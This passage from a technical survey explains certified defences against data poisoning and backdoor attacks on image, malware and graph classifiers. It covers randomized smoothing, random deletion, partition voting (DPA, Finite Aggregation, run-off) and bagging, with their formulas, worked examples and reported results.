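$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|_2^2 + \|\delta_2\|_2^2 + \dots + \|\delta_n\|_2^2} \;<\; R.$$

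The formula for $R$ is the same as for a single image, but the left-hand side now sums changes across all $n$ examples. If the attacker moves $m$ examples by $\varepsilon$ each, the sum under the root is $m\varepsilon^2$, so the attack uses $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$ of the budget. A radius of 2 therefore covers one example moved by less than 2, or 100 examples moved by less than 0.2 each.

According to Levine and Feizi, 2 pixels was also the largest certificate that Weber and colleagues had reported on two-class MNIST, which has 13,007 images. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning four pixels from black to white uses up this budget for the entire training set. Replacing one image with another that differs completely in 100 of its 784 pixels would be a change of size 10. The certificate therefore does not cover even one arbitrary modification, which has a symmetric difference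 of only 2.

Levine and Feizi attribute this to a known weakness of smoothing, whose certificates scale badly with the number of dimensions. The training set here has about 10 million pixel values, so Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ on all of them has a length of about 3,200, more than a thousand times the certified distance.

*RAB* can, however, cover an attack that is too large for any defence that counts examples: one that blends a faint pattern into every training image. On two-class MNIST, the symmetric difference is then 26,014, twice the number of images, and no vote over disjoint groups can certify against it. Under *RAB*, the attack's size is about $114\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the pattern's length in each image, so a radius of 2 covers the attack as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0175.

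Like other certificates for the training set, this one also holds for test inputs that already contain a trigger. The general theorem of Weber and colleagues can cover simultaneous changes to the training set and the test input if noise is added to both.

Weber and colleagues tested *RAB* with triggers of length 0.1, on inputs for which the attack had fooled an ordinary model. *RAB* certified a correct prediction for about 24% of these inputs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for 9% to 16% on ImageNette. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than four percentage points. Models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so *RAB* also adds noise to the test image. The noise pattern is fixed for each model and derived from a hash of the model file. Adding noise to the test image raised certified accuracy on ImageNette at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

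For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Weber and colleagues calculated the vote exactly, without training any models on noisy data. This method takes about 2.5 seconds per input. On Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 e-mails, it certified between 33% and 42% of the messages with triggers and classified 98.4% of clean messages correctly.

*RAB* adds no noise to labels, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping may still succeed against it. A backdoor attack such as BadNets also changes the labels of the images it poisons, so the guarantee compares the poisoned model with one trained on clean images that still carry the attacker's labels.

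*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) includes the labels by taking an $\ell_0$ norm over all training features, all training labels and the test input. This budget counts individual entries, so replacing one MNIST image and its label can count as up to 785 changes, and it cannot represent an inserted example. Rose and Oprea's budget instead combines a count of altered examples with a limit on the change to each.

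### Insertions and deletions in test inputs

Some test inputs have no fixed length either. A program file is a sequence of bytes, and the author of a piece of malware can insert or delete bytes to escape detection. Huang and colleagues reject $\ell_p$ balls for such files because the balls contain only sequences of the same length and exclude even slightly misaligned ones. They count edits instead, and the three common ways of doing so correspond to the budgets for datasets, apart from the role of order:

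| Edits allowed, each counted once | Distance between sequences | Counterpart for datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | Hamming distance | Replacement-only budget |
| Insertions and deletions | Longest-common-subsequence distance | Symmetric difference |
| All three | Levenshtein distance | Edit distance |

*RS-Del* certifies these distances by random deletion. It deletes each byte with probability $p$, classifies what remains and takes a vote over many such copies. Deletion alone also protects against insertions and substitutions. If it happens to remove every byte that the attacker edited, the classifier sees a sequence that the original file could have produced too. After $r$ edits of any kind, the winner's share $\mu$ is still at least $\mu - 1 + p^r$. In a two-class task with no adjustment of the decision threshold, the winner needs half the votes, so the certified radius is

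$$\left\lfloor \frac{\log(3/2 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, even a unanimous vote certifies no more than 138 edits. Huang and colleagues report a median certified radius of 137 bytes on one malware dataset, with 96.5% accuracy before any attack, compared with 98.9% for the undefended model. At a radius of 128 bytes, certified accuracy was 91%. The median radius is about 0.06% of a file's length, but small edits matter in malware detection. In a set of detection rules they examined, 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. They also tested randomized ablation, which covers only substitutions. When both methods hid the same share of bytes, random deletion had higher certified accuracy at every radius.

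The same approach works for text. *CERT-ED* (2024) and *AdaptDel* (2025) both certify against general edits using only deletions. *CERT-ED* deletes tokens, which are words or word fragments. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts changes to individual characters.

Point clouds, such as the output of a 3D scanner, are even closer to training sets because their points have no order. Huang and colleagues describe a defence by Liu and others that uses random subsampling to certify point-cloud classifiers against inserted, deleted and substituted points. As with datasets, the edit distance between two point clouds depends only on their sizes and the size of their overlap. This made it possible to prove a tight certificate, which Huang and colleagues could not do for sequences. The choice between a norm and a count of edits therefore depends on the type of object,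 not on whether the attack comes before or after training. The timing still determines how much computation certification takes. *RS-Del* needs on the order of 1,000 runs of a trained model to certify a file, whereas the same number of samples from a training set would mean training 1,000 models.

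## Certifying a symmetric-difference budget by voting over partitions

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) is a vote over separate groups of training data, called partitions. It works with any number of classes and any deterministic learner, including a deep neural network.

### The procedure and its radius

DPA needs a hash function $h$, a fixed rule that turns any training example into an integer. It works in three steps:

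1. Put each training example $z$ into partition number $h(z) \bmod k$. The partitions are disjoint and together contain the whole training set.
2. Train one base classifier on each partition. Training must be deterministic, so that the same partition always produces the same classifier.
3. To classify an input $x$, run all $k$ base classifiers and count the votes $n_c$ for each class $c$. The class with the most votes wins, and in a tie the class with the smaller index wins.

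If $c$ is the winning class, the prediction has the certified radius

$$\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$, and 0 otherwise. Apart from this correction, the radius is half the vote gap, rounded down.

The proof takes four steps. Let $D'$ be any poisoned training set whose symmetric difference from $D$ is at most $\rho(x)$.

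1. A partition changes only if it gains or loses an example. Each inserted or removed example has one hash value and so belongs to one partition. At most $\rho(x)$ partitions therefore differ between $D$ and $D'$.
2. An unchanged partition produces the same classifier and the same vote, so at most $\rho(x)$ votes differ.
3. A changed vote can take one vote from $c$ and give one to a rival $c'$. This narrows the gap between them by at most two, so the whole attack narrows it by at most $2\rho(x)$.
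4. By the definition of $\rho(x)$, the gap to each rival was at least $2\rho(x) + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$. What remains is at least 1 against a rival that would win a tie and at least 0 against one that would lose it, so $c$ still wins.

Suppose ten filters sort a message into one of three folders. Seven vote for "spam", two for "promotions" and one for "personal", and ties go to the folder that comes first in this list. The radius is $\lfloor (7-2)/2 \rfloor = 2$. At worst, two inserted reports leave "spam" ahead of "promotions" by 5 votes to 4, so the message stays in "spam", but three could make the count 4 to 5. A modification can change two votes, so one modification is safe, but two could make the count 3 to 6.

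The tie-breaking rule matters only when the gap is even. With votes of 6, 2 and 2, two insertions could produce a 4 to 4 tie, which "spam" wins, so the radius is 2. If "promotions" came first in the list, the radius would be 1. Likewise, the radius of 19 for a vote of 70 to 30 rises to 20 if the leading class wins ties.

### Where the bound is loose

The proof assumes that every poisoned example lands in a different partition, that each one changes a vote, and that every changed vote goes to the strongest rival. Real attacks usually fall short of this worst case. For instance, 448 poisoned examples assigned at random to 1,200 partitions reach only about 374 of them.

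An attacker who knows the hash function may be able to spread the poison more evenly across partitions. Levine and Feizi use the sum of pixel values as the hash, which is easy to adjust. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, make the hash harder to manipulate by using a randomly weighted sum modulo a large prime. The certificate is valid with either hash because it allows for a perfectly even spread.

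A vote can withstand more label changes than arbitrary modifications, because neither of these hashes uses the label and so a relabelled image can change only one vote. In the example with ten filters, the vote of 7 to 2 withstands two label changes but only one arbitrary modification. Levine and Feizi build on this in a semi-supervised variant of DPA for attackers who can change only labels.

A base classifier may also keep its vote when its partition contains poison. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, a 2026 paper, exploits this for label changes. Its method, EnsembleCert, uses the internals of the base classifiers to calculate how they respond to changed labels, instead of assuming that one change is always enough to flip a vote. For very wide neural networks, the calculation is exact and takes polynomial time. With robust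 base classifiers, a few partitions gave stronger guarantees than very many small ones.

### Results and the ceiling of half the partitions

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the set of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | $k$ | Average examples per partition | Accuracy of one base classifier | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Ceiling $k/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
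| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | 500 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 50 |

No radius can exceed $k/2$, because even a unanimous vote has a gap of only $k$, and each poisoned example can narrow it by two. A larger radius therefore needs more partitions, which leaves fewer examples in each, so the base classifiers make more errors and agree less often. The larger number of partitions still increases the median radius on MNIST, but it lowers both the median radius and the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

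With about 50 examples per partition, base classifiers reach 77% accuracy on MNIST but only 23% on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference between the certified radii on the two datasets comes from how many examples a classifier needs to learn each task.

The median also doesn't show that the certified-accuracy curves for different values of $k$ cross. Wang and colleagues retrained DPA on CIFAR-10 and measured certified accuracy at several budgets. At a budget of 10, the ensemble with 50 partitions is slightly ahead, with 46.44% against 44.31% for the one with 250. At 20, the smaller ensemble drops to 19.36%, while the larger one still has 34.01%. Beyond 25, the smaller ensemble can certify nothing, whereas the larger one certifies 13.55% at a budget of 50. A defender should therefore choose $k$ by its certified accuracy at the budget that matters to them rather than by its median.

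### Choosing the number of partitions

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a harder task, ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.53% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 35.92% with three partitions and to 18.29% with 16. With 16 partitions, the defender would lose 34 percentage points of accuracy for protection against at most eight insertions or removals in a dataset of over a million images.

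The loss was smaller on an easier version of the task, in which a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the top 100. Accuracy fell from 97.03% for the single model to 83.17% with 16 partitions.

Wang and Feizi derive a rule of thumb from these results. The largest $k$ that preserves accuracy is roughly the dataset size divided by the number of examples one classifier needs to reach the target accuracy. If a mail provider has 100,000 reports and a filter needs 2,000 to work well, $k$ should be about 50, which limits the certified budget to 25. The provider can estimate how many reports a filter needs by training a single small model, without building any ensembles.

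The rule uses the accuracy of one base classifier as a pessimistic estimate of the ensemble's accuracy. On ImageNet with three partitions, the estimate was close, at 32.88% for the base classifier and 35.92% for the vote. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, it was far too low. The base classifiers were right half the time, but the vote was right 93% of the time because their errors were spread over nine wrong digits.

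Training many base classifiers can take less time than training one large model, because each example goes to only one base classifier, and a classifier that learns from less data can be smaller. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network layer by $\sqrt{k}$, because computation grows roughly with the square of the width. Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours on one graphics card, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model. But classifying the 50,000 test images took 119 seconds instead of 15, partly because each narrow network still needs a final layer for 1,000 classes.

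DPA can also weaken attacks that exceed its certified radius. Wang and Feizi planted a black square in randomly chosen training images and changed their labels to a target class. With a 16-by-16-pixel square in 32 images, the attack succeeded on 70% of test images against the single model and 23% against DPA with 16 partitions. With a single black pixel in 1,281 images, DPA reduced the success rate from 67% to 0.35%.

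Wang and Feizi attribute this protection to "poisoning overfitting", in which a model that sees only a few poisoned images memorises them without learning the trigger well enough to respond to it in new images. Dilution can't explain the protection, because the share of poison in an average partition is the same as in the whole dataset. Stronger attacks overcome it. With the large square in 384 images, the attack succeeded on 98% of test images against the single model and on 97% against 16 partitions.

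*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. With 20% of the training data poisoned, using more partitions lowered both targeted misclassification and overall accuracy. Targeted misclassification stayed below 1% up to a poisoning rate of 15% but reached 28% at 40%. These results were measured against particular attacks, and no DPA certificate could cover such poisoning rates at ordinary partition sizes. To keep even 15% of a dataset under the $k/2$ ceiling, partitions could average only about three examples.

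### Mistakes that void the proof

An implementation can violate one of the proof's assumptions and still produce plausible votes and radii. This usually happens because some step lets one training example affect several partitions.

A common mistake is to assign examples to partitions by position. Shuffling the row numbers with a fixed random seed before splitting is as unsafe as assigning examples in order of arrival. Sorting by content first doesn't help, because a new example that sorts to the front shifts the rank of every other one. Levine and Feizi assign examples by sorted rank in their semi-supervised variant to get partitions of equal size, but this is safe only because the attacker there can change labels but can't add or remove images. The number of partitions $k$ must not depend on the size of the received dataset either, since changing $k$ reassigns almost every example.

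Normalisation causes a less obvious error. Image classifiers usually subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. If these constants come from the full training set, one inserted image changes them for every base classifier. The effect may well be tiny, but the proof can then no longer rule out that a single insertion changes all $k$ votes. Levine and Feizi found this error in the code they started from, which used constants from the full training set even when training on a small subset. They call it minor and correct it by computing the constants separately for each partition.

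Processing each image on its own causes no such problem. On GTSRB, where lighting varies widely, Levine and Feizi used histogram equalisation to even out the brightness of each image. With 50 partitions, this raised the median radius from 20 to 23 and clean accuracy from 89.20% to 91.84%.

Other steps that use the whole dataset carry the same risk as normalisation. A text filter may build its vocabulary from all the messages, or a provider may discard outliers before partitioning. If outliers are discarded this way, one inserted example can shift a class centre and so change which genuine examples remain in other partitions.

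*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) describes a case outside classification. In programming by example, a system writes a program from rows of sample inputs and outputs. The defence divides the rows into groups, generates a program from each and compares the programs' outputs on a common set of inputs. If the system collected constants for its programs from all the rows, one corrupted row could change the candidate programs for several groups and void the certificate. The prototype therefore fixes the vocabulary, including constants, before it divides the rows.

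An implementation must also fix the data order and the random seeds. Levine and Feizi use each partition's number as its seed. A single seed for all partitions is also valid, but it makes the classifiers' errors more alike. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, separate seeds raised clean accuracy from 92.90% to 93.36% but lowered the median radius from 513 to 509.

Sorting each partition by pixel values, as Levine and Feizi do, is slow for large datasets. Wang and Feizi instead sort by their weighted hash, which is faster but determines the order only if no two examples have the same hash value. They estimate the chance of a collision in their ImageNet training set at about $10^{-17}$, assuming the weights are random and independent of the data. If an attacker knows the weights and can construct collisions, an implementation also needs a fixed rule for ordering examples with equal hashes.

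Tuning on all the data is easy to overlook because it often happens before the final training run. If a provider tries several learning rates on this week's reports and keeps the best, an inserted report may change the choice and therefore every filter. Early stopping with a shared validation set creates the same dependence, as does choosing $k$ by the rule of thumb above if the trial model learns from the received data. The provider can avoid this by tuning on separate, trusted data or by tuning each base classifier within its own partition.

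### Data whose examples depend on each other

The hash requirement is harder to meet when examples refer to each other, as in a graph. An edge between two users of a social network, for example, has no content apart from the users it connects. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA to such data. The attacker may alter a set of objects, such as edges or labels, and the partition of each must not depend on the value of any other.

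The hash can assign each edge to one partition using the features of its two endpoints, and the usual argument then applies. This works as long as the attacker can't alter the features, because changing one node's features could move all of its edges to other partitions.

With a less suitable hash, one altered object might affect up to $d_h$ partitions and change as many votes, which would shrink the radius by roughly a factor of $d_h$. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* also cautions that the symmetric difference is not always an appropriate distance for general data.

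### Finite Aggregation

DPA treats every vote for the winning class as equally easy to turn. Wang and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by using each example in several base classifiers and checking how those particular classifiers vote. Their method, Finite Aggregation, adds a whole number $d$, called the spreading degree:

1. Split the training set by hash into $kd$ small buckets.
2. Spread each bucket to $d$ of $kd$ training subsets, following a fixed pattern that gives every subset exactly $d$ buckets.
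3. Train a base classifier on each subset and take the vote of all $kd$ classifiers.

Each classifier still learns from $1/k$ of the data on average, as in DPA, and with $d = 1$ the two methods coincide.

A poisoned example now affects the $d$ classifiers that use its bucket. Suppose the attacker wants to replace the winner $c$ with a rival $c'$. A classifier that voted for $c$ can narrow the gap by two and one that voted for a third class by one, while one that already voted for $c'$ can't narrow it at all. Let $p_c$ be the share of all votes that go to $c$, and $p_{c|j}$ its share among the classifiers that use bucket $j$. The theorem guarantees the prediction against $r$ insertions or removals if, for every rival $c'$,

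$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{worst } r}\left(1 + p_{c|j} - p_{c'|j}\right) \;\le\; p_c - p_{c'} - \frac{\mathbb{1}[c' < c]}{kd}.$$

The sum runs over the $r$ buckets with the largest values of the expression in brackets. No value exceeds 2, the value that DPA's bound assumes for every poisoned example, so the new bound is never worse than DPA's for a given set of votes.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an example. In DPA, three of six classifiers vote "cat", and the other three vote "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can change a "cat" vote to "dog", tying the two classes at 2 to 2. In Finite Aggregation with $d = 2$, twelve classifiers split 6, 2, 2 and 2, in the same proportions. Each bucket feeds two classifiers, and in this example no bucket feeds two that both vote "cat". One poisoned example can therefore remove only one "cat" vote while adding two "dog" votes,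 which leaves "cat" ahead by 5 to 4. The gap shrinks by 3/12 of the votes, compared with 2/6 in DPA.

The largest gains over DPA all came with $d = 32$:

| Dataset | $k$ | Budget | DPA | Finite Aggregation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% | 3.87 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% | 4.77 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, for example, it was 70.15% for DPA and 70.44% for Finite Aggregation. Individual radii increased only modestly in that setting. When Wang and colleagues applied both bounds to the same classifiers, the new bound increased the radius of 38% of the test images, by an average of 1.18.

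The number of networks to train grows with $d$, and the MNIST result required 38,400 instead of 1,200. The extra networks don't increase the largest radius that can be certified. In a unanimous vote every bucket has the maximum value of 2, so the radius is again at most $k/2$.

As $d$ tends to infinity, the fixed subsets resemble independent random samples in which each example appears with probability $1/k$. This links Finite Aggregation to defences based on bagging.

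### Run-off election

Another way to improve the bound is to use the votes that go to neither of the two leading classes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) does this with a second round of voting. The first round is an ordinary vote that selects the top two classes. In the second, every base classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Neural networks already compute a score for every class, so the second round needs no further training.

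The attacker now has more ways to change the result, and the certificate has to cover all of them. One is to get the winner eliminated in the first round, which requires two other classes to overtake it. Another is to make the runner-up win the second round. A third is to help another class overtake the runner-up, possibly by taking votes away from the runner-up, and then beat the winner in the second round. The bound is the smallest number of changes that could achieve any of these.

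When the classifiers come from DPA, overtaking a single class works as before, with each changed vote narrowing the gap by at most two. Eliminating the winner in the first round is harder to calculate, because the attacker has to close two gaps at once. Changing one vote from the winner to one of the rivals narrows that rival's gap by two and the other's by one. If the gaps are $i$ and $j$, both at least 2, the number of changes needed is

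$$N(i,j) = 1 + \min\{N(i-1,\,j-2),\; N(i-2,\,j-1)\}.$$

Once either gap is 1 or less, half the larger gap, rounded up, is enough. A computer can fill in a table of these values quickly.

In the earlier example, seven of the ten filters voted for "spam", two for "promotions" and one for "personal". If the filter that chose "personal" scores "spam" above "promotions", "spam" wins the run-off between those two by 8 to 2. "Promotions" would need four changed votes to win, since three would produce a tie that goes to "spam". If both filters that chose "promotions" score "spam" above "personal", "spam" would win a run-off against "personal" by 9 to 1, and "personal" would need five changed votes to win. Eliminating "spam" in the first round also takes five. Under these assumptions, the prediction is safe against three insertions or removals, one more than under DPA. Rezaei and colleagues state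 their theorem with a strict inequality, so their certificate for this example would be 4, not 3.

With the same base classifiers, the run-off raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 32.42% to 37.15% at a budget of 500, and on CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions from 18.99% to 23.16% at a budget of 40. It helps most at large budgets. At small budgets it can slightly lower certified accuracy, because it also uses scores from classifiers whose first choice was neither of the top two classes, and those scores may be unreliable. On GTSRB with 100 partitions, for example, certified accuracy fell from 46.16% to 46.09% at a budget of 5.

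The run-off also takes much less time to train than Finite Aggregation. Training its 250 networks for CIFAR-10 took about three hours, while Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$ took 47.3 hours. At a budget of 40, the run-off certified 23.16% of the test images and Finite Aggregation certified 21.99%. At a budget of 10, Finite Aggregation was slightly ahead, with 46.52% against 46.14%. Rezaei and colleagues also combined the two methods and certified 26.38% at a budget of 40.

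The largest improvement in their results comes from a boosted version of DPA, which trains $d$ networks on each partition with different seeds and averages their scores before the vote. The $d$ networks for a partition together cast one vote, so DPA's proof still applies. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, boosted DPA with a run-off certified 47.61% at a budget of 20, nearly 28 points more than Finite Aggregation. Without the run-off, it certified 46.95%, so the run-off added less than a point.

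That result also needs some caution. With $d = 16$, boosted DPA certified 25.97% at the same budget, so doubling the number of networks appears to have added 21 points. In the other settings where Rezaei and colleagues doubled $d$, certified accuracy changed by less than one point. Something other than averaging, such as a difference in how the networks were trained, probably contributed to the larger gain.

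## Certifying a budget in which a modification counts once

A vote over partitions has to count a modification as two changes. Bagging instead trains each base classifier on its own random sample of the data, and Jia and colleagues certify the resulting vote against an edit-distance budget, in which a modification counts once, like an insertion or a removal.

### The certificate for bagging

The procedure has five steps:

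1. Draw $k$ examples at random from the $n$ training examples, with replacement. Call this sample a bag. (In DPA, $k$ was the number of partitions; here it is the size of a bag.)
2. Train a base classifier on the bag.
3. Repeat both steps $N$ times and count the votes for each class on a test input.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower confidence bound $p_A$ on the probability that a random bag votes for the leading class, and an upper bound $p_B$ for the runner-up. If $p_A$ does not exceed $p_B$, abstain.
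5. Find the largest budget that satisfies the condition below.

The certificate applies to an idealised classifier, the vote of models trained on all $n^k$ possible bags. The $N$ trained models only estimate that vote. Because the analysis concerns probabilities, training can be random, whereas DPA needs fixed seeds.

Suppose the poisoned training set $D'$ has $n'$ examples and shares $m = |D \cap D'|$ of them with the clean set $D$. The possible bags then fall into three groups:

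- Bags that contain only shared examples can occur before and after the attack, and their votes stay the same. The probability of each one changes by the factor $(n/n')^k$.
- Bags with a removed example made up a share $1 - (m/n)^k$ of the clean draws and can no longer occur. In the worst case, all of them had voted for the winner.
- Bags with an inserted example make up a share $1 - (m/n')^k$ of the poisoned draws. In the worst case, all of them vote for the runner-up.

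After the attack, the winner therefore keeps a share of at least $(n/n')^k\,[\,p_A - 1 + (m/n)^k\,]$, and the runner-up has at most $(n/n')^k\,p_B + 1 - (m/n')^k$. The winner stays ahead if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by $(n'/n)^k$ and rearranging gives the condition

$$\left(\frac{n'}{n}\right)^k - 2\left(\frac{|D \cap D'|}{n}\right)^k + 1 \;<\; p_A - p_B.$$

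Jia and colleagues also include two rounding terms, each smaller than $1/n^k$ and so negligible. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, to prove that no base classifier can do worse than this worst case. Certifying an edit distance of $r$ requires the condition to hold for every dataset size from $n-r$ to $n+r$.

### What the tightness theorem claims

Jia and colleagues also prove that their radius is tight. For any larger budget, there is a base learner whose vote probabilities match the two bounds, and a poisoned dataset within that budget that makes the winner lose or tie. The theorem requires that both bounds can be exact at once, which means that $p_A + p_B$ is at most 1 and the other classes can account for the remaining votes. It also ignores the rounding terms.

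The proof uses an artificial learner that votes for the runner-up whenever a bag contains an inserted example. A real neural network that sees one bad image among 100 will often vote as before, so a particular model may withstand more changes than its radius. The theorem shows only that nobody can prove a larger radius from the two vote probabilities alone. Rose and Oprea, who obtain the same certificate for replacement-only attackers by a different method, call it pessimistic to assume that a single poisoned example compromises a base learner.

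### Modifications, insertions and removals compared

When an attacker uses only one kind of change, the condition simplifies. Write $g = p_A - p_B$ for the vote gap. Jia and colleagues state the three cases as corollaries, which give the following radii for $n = 60{,}000$ and $k = 100$:

| Attack | Requirement on $r$ | $g = 0.1$ | $g = 0.4$ | $g = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifications only | $r < n\,\big(1 - \sqrt[k]{1 - g/2}\,\big)$ | 30 | 133 | 305 |
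| Insertions only | $r < n\,\big(\sqrt[k]{1 + g} - 1\big)$ | 57 | 202 | 353 |
| Removals only | $r < n\,\big(1 - \sqrt[k]{1 - g}\,\big)$ | 63 | 305 | 957 |

Suppose 90% of bags vote for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, a gap of 0.8. Modifications replace bags that vote for the winner with bags that vote for the runner-up, so the classes tie when 40% of bags contain a modified example. Insertions add bags for the runner-up but shrink both classes' clean shares proportionally, so a tie occurs only when about 44% of bags contain an inserted example. Removals add no votes, so the attacker must eliminate 80% of the clean bags, all of them the winner's, to leave each class with 10% of the original bags.

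The step from 40% to 80% more than triples the number of examples because bags overlap. As an attack reaches more bags, its next example is more likely to be in one it has already reached. At small gaps there is little overlap, so insertions and removals have nearly the same radius, and a modification uses up about twice as much of the gap as either.

Partition voting treats a removal like an insertion because DPA has a fixed list of partitions. If a partition loses an example, DPA retrains its classifier on a new set of examples, and the new classifier may vote for the runner-up. In bagging, a removal creates no new possible bags, so the vote of every bag that remains possible is already part of the count.

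An attacker who may use all three operations can do no more with an edit distance of $r$ than one who makes $r$ modifications. Jia and colleagues found in their experiments that the curves for the two attackers coincide. Their formula for the worst dataset size shows that they always do, because another size becomes worst only at budgets where modifications alone would already require a gap above 1. The edit radius in the example is therefore 305.

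### The same condition for a symmetric-difference budget

Jia and colleagues give no certificate for the symmetric difference. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses only their condition.

If the attacker removes $a$ examples and inserts $b$, then $m = n - a$ and $n' = n - a + b$, so the left-hand side of the condition becomes

$$F(a,b) = \left(1 + \frac{b-a}{n}\right)^k - 2\left(1 - \frac{a}{n}\right)^k + 1.$$

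A symmetric-difference budget of $\rho$ allows every $a$ and $b$ with $a + b \le \rho$. Since $F$ grows with $b$, the attacker should spend the whole budget and set $b = \rho - a$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is then

$$\frac{2k}{n}\left[\left(1 - \frac{a}{n}\right)^{k-1} - \left(1 + \frac{\rho - 2a}{n}\right)^{k-1}\right],$$

which is negative for every $a$ below $\rho$. Each removal that replaces an insertion weakens the attack, so pure insertion is the worst case. The symmetric-difference radius equals the insertion radius, 353 in the example.

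The general conversion correctly turns an edit radius of 305 into a symmetric-difference radius of 305, but this is 48 changes below the 353 certified directly. The gap is larger in the other direction, where halving 353 gives 176 modifications and the direct calculation certifies 305. The artificial learner from the tightness proof also works when the attacker only inserts examples, so the vote probabilities alone can't certify a symmetric-difference radius above 353.

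A defender with separate limits on removals and insertions can substitute them into $F$. With the same gap of 0.8, the prediction is safe against an attack that makes 100 removals and 340 insertions. That attack has a symmetric difference of 440 and an edit distance of 340, so neither general radius covers it.

### The cost of sampling

Nobody can train $60{,}000^{100}$ models, so Jia and colleagues train $N = 1{,}000$ and estimate the vote. They limit the probability of an estimation error to $\alpha = 0.001$ for the whole test set of 10,000 images, so with probability at least 99.9%, every radius the procedure returns is valid.

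All the test images share the same 1,000 models. To keep the total failure probability below 0.001, the procedure divides it among the 10,000 images and then among the ten classes, which leaves $10^{-8}$ for each bound. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the lower bound on the true share is only $(10^{-8})^{1/1000}$, or 98.2%. For $n = 60{,}000$ and $k = 100$, this limits the edit radius to 393, compared with 414 if the defender knew that the true share was 100%.

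Sampling reduces the edit radius more when the vote is less one-sided. With 900 votes to 100, the observed gap is 0.8, but the guaranteed gap is about 0.68, and the edit radius falls from 305 to a little under 250. More models would bring the bounds closer to the observed shares. Jia and colleagues found that the choice of $\alpha$ makes little difference, whereas a larger $N$ increases certified accuracy.

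The bags are small, which keeps the compute needed for training manageable. On MNIST, 1,000 bags of 100 images contain 100,000 images, which is less than two passes through the training set. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and still name the thousands of base learners as a limitation of their approach.

The gap between the idealised vote and the trained models also matters if the attacker knows the bags. Chen and colleagues examine ordinary bagging with a fixed, reproducible set of bags. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 pictures of clothing, they drew 50 bags with 2% of the images each. Each image is in one bag on average, but by chance a few are in six or seven, and five such images may reach more than half the bags. Certified accuracy was 72.8% at a budget of two changes and zero at five. When a hash function assigned the images to the bags, it was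 87.7% at two changes and 86.4% at five. A defender who relies on random bags should therefore draw them only after the data have arrived, so that the attacker can't target the images that many bags share.

### Results for bagging on image data

On MNIST, with $k = 100$ and $N = 1{,}000$, Jia and colleagues report 91.1% certified accuracy at 100 poisoned examples of any kind. With 100 modifications, 15.4% of bags contain a poisoned image, so each certified prediction has a guaranteed gap of at least 30.7 percentage points.

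Smaller bags are less likely to contain poison. If the vote gap stayed at 0.8, reducing $k$ from 100 to 30 would increase the edit radius from 305 to about 1,000, but smaller bags tend to reduce the gap.

On the smaller task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, bagging certified 96.95% of test images at 50 poisoned examples. Two earlier methods, one based on differential privacy and one that randomly flips pixels and labels, certified none. The flipping method certifies a number of changed pixels and labels, which Jia and colleagues divide by 785 to convert to whole images. It looks weak partly because it was not designed to be measured in whole images.

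On CIFAR-10, where a classifier needs more images to learn the task, Jia and colleagues use bags of 500 images drawn from the 50,000 in the training set. At that bag size, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies an edit radius of only 65.

Transfer learning makes smaller bags practical. Jia and colleagues took a network that others had trained on ImageNet, used it to extract features from the CIFAR-10 images, and trained only simple classifiers on those features. Bags of 100 were then enough, and certified accuracy rose substantially. The smaller bags also raise the largest possible edit radius from 65 to 327. But the certificate assumes that nobody poisoned the ImageNet network.

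### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among training examples rather than among models. In kNN, a fixed number of the examples closest to the test input vote, and in rNN, all examples within a fixed distance of it vote. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* certifies both for an attack budget measured in edit distance.

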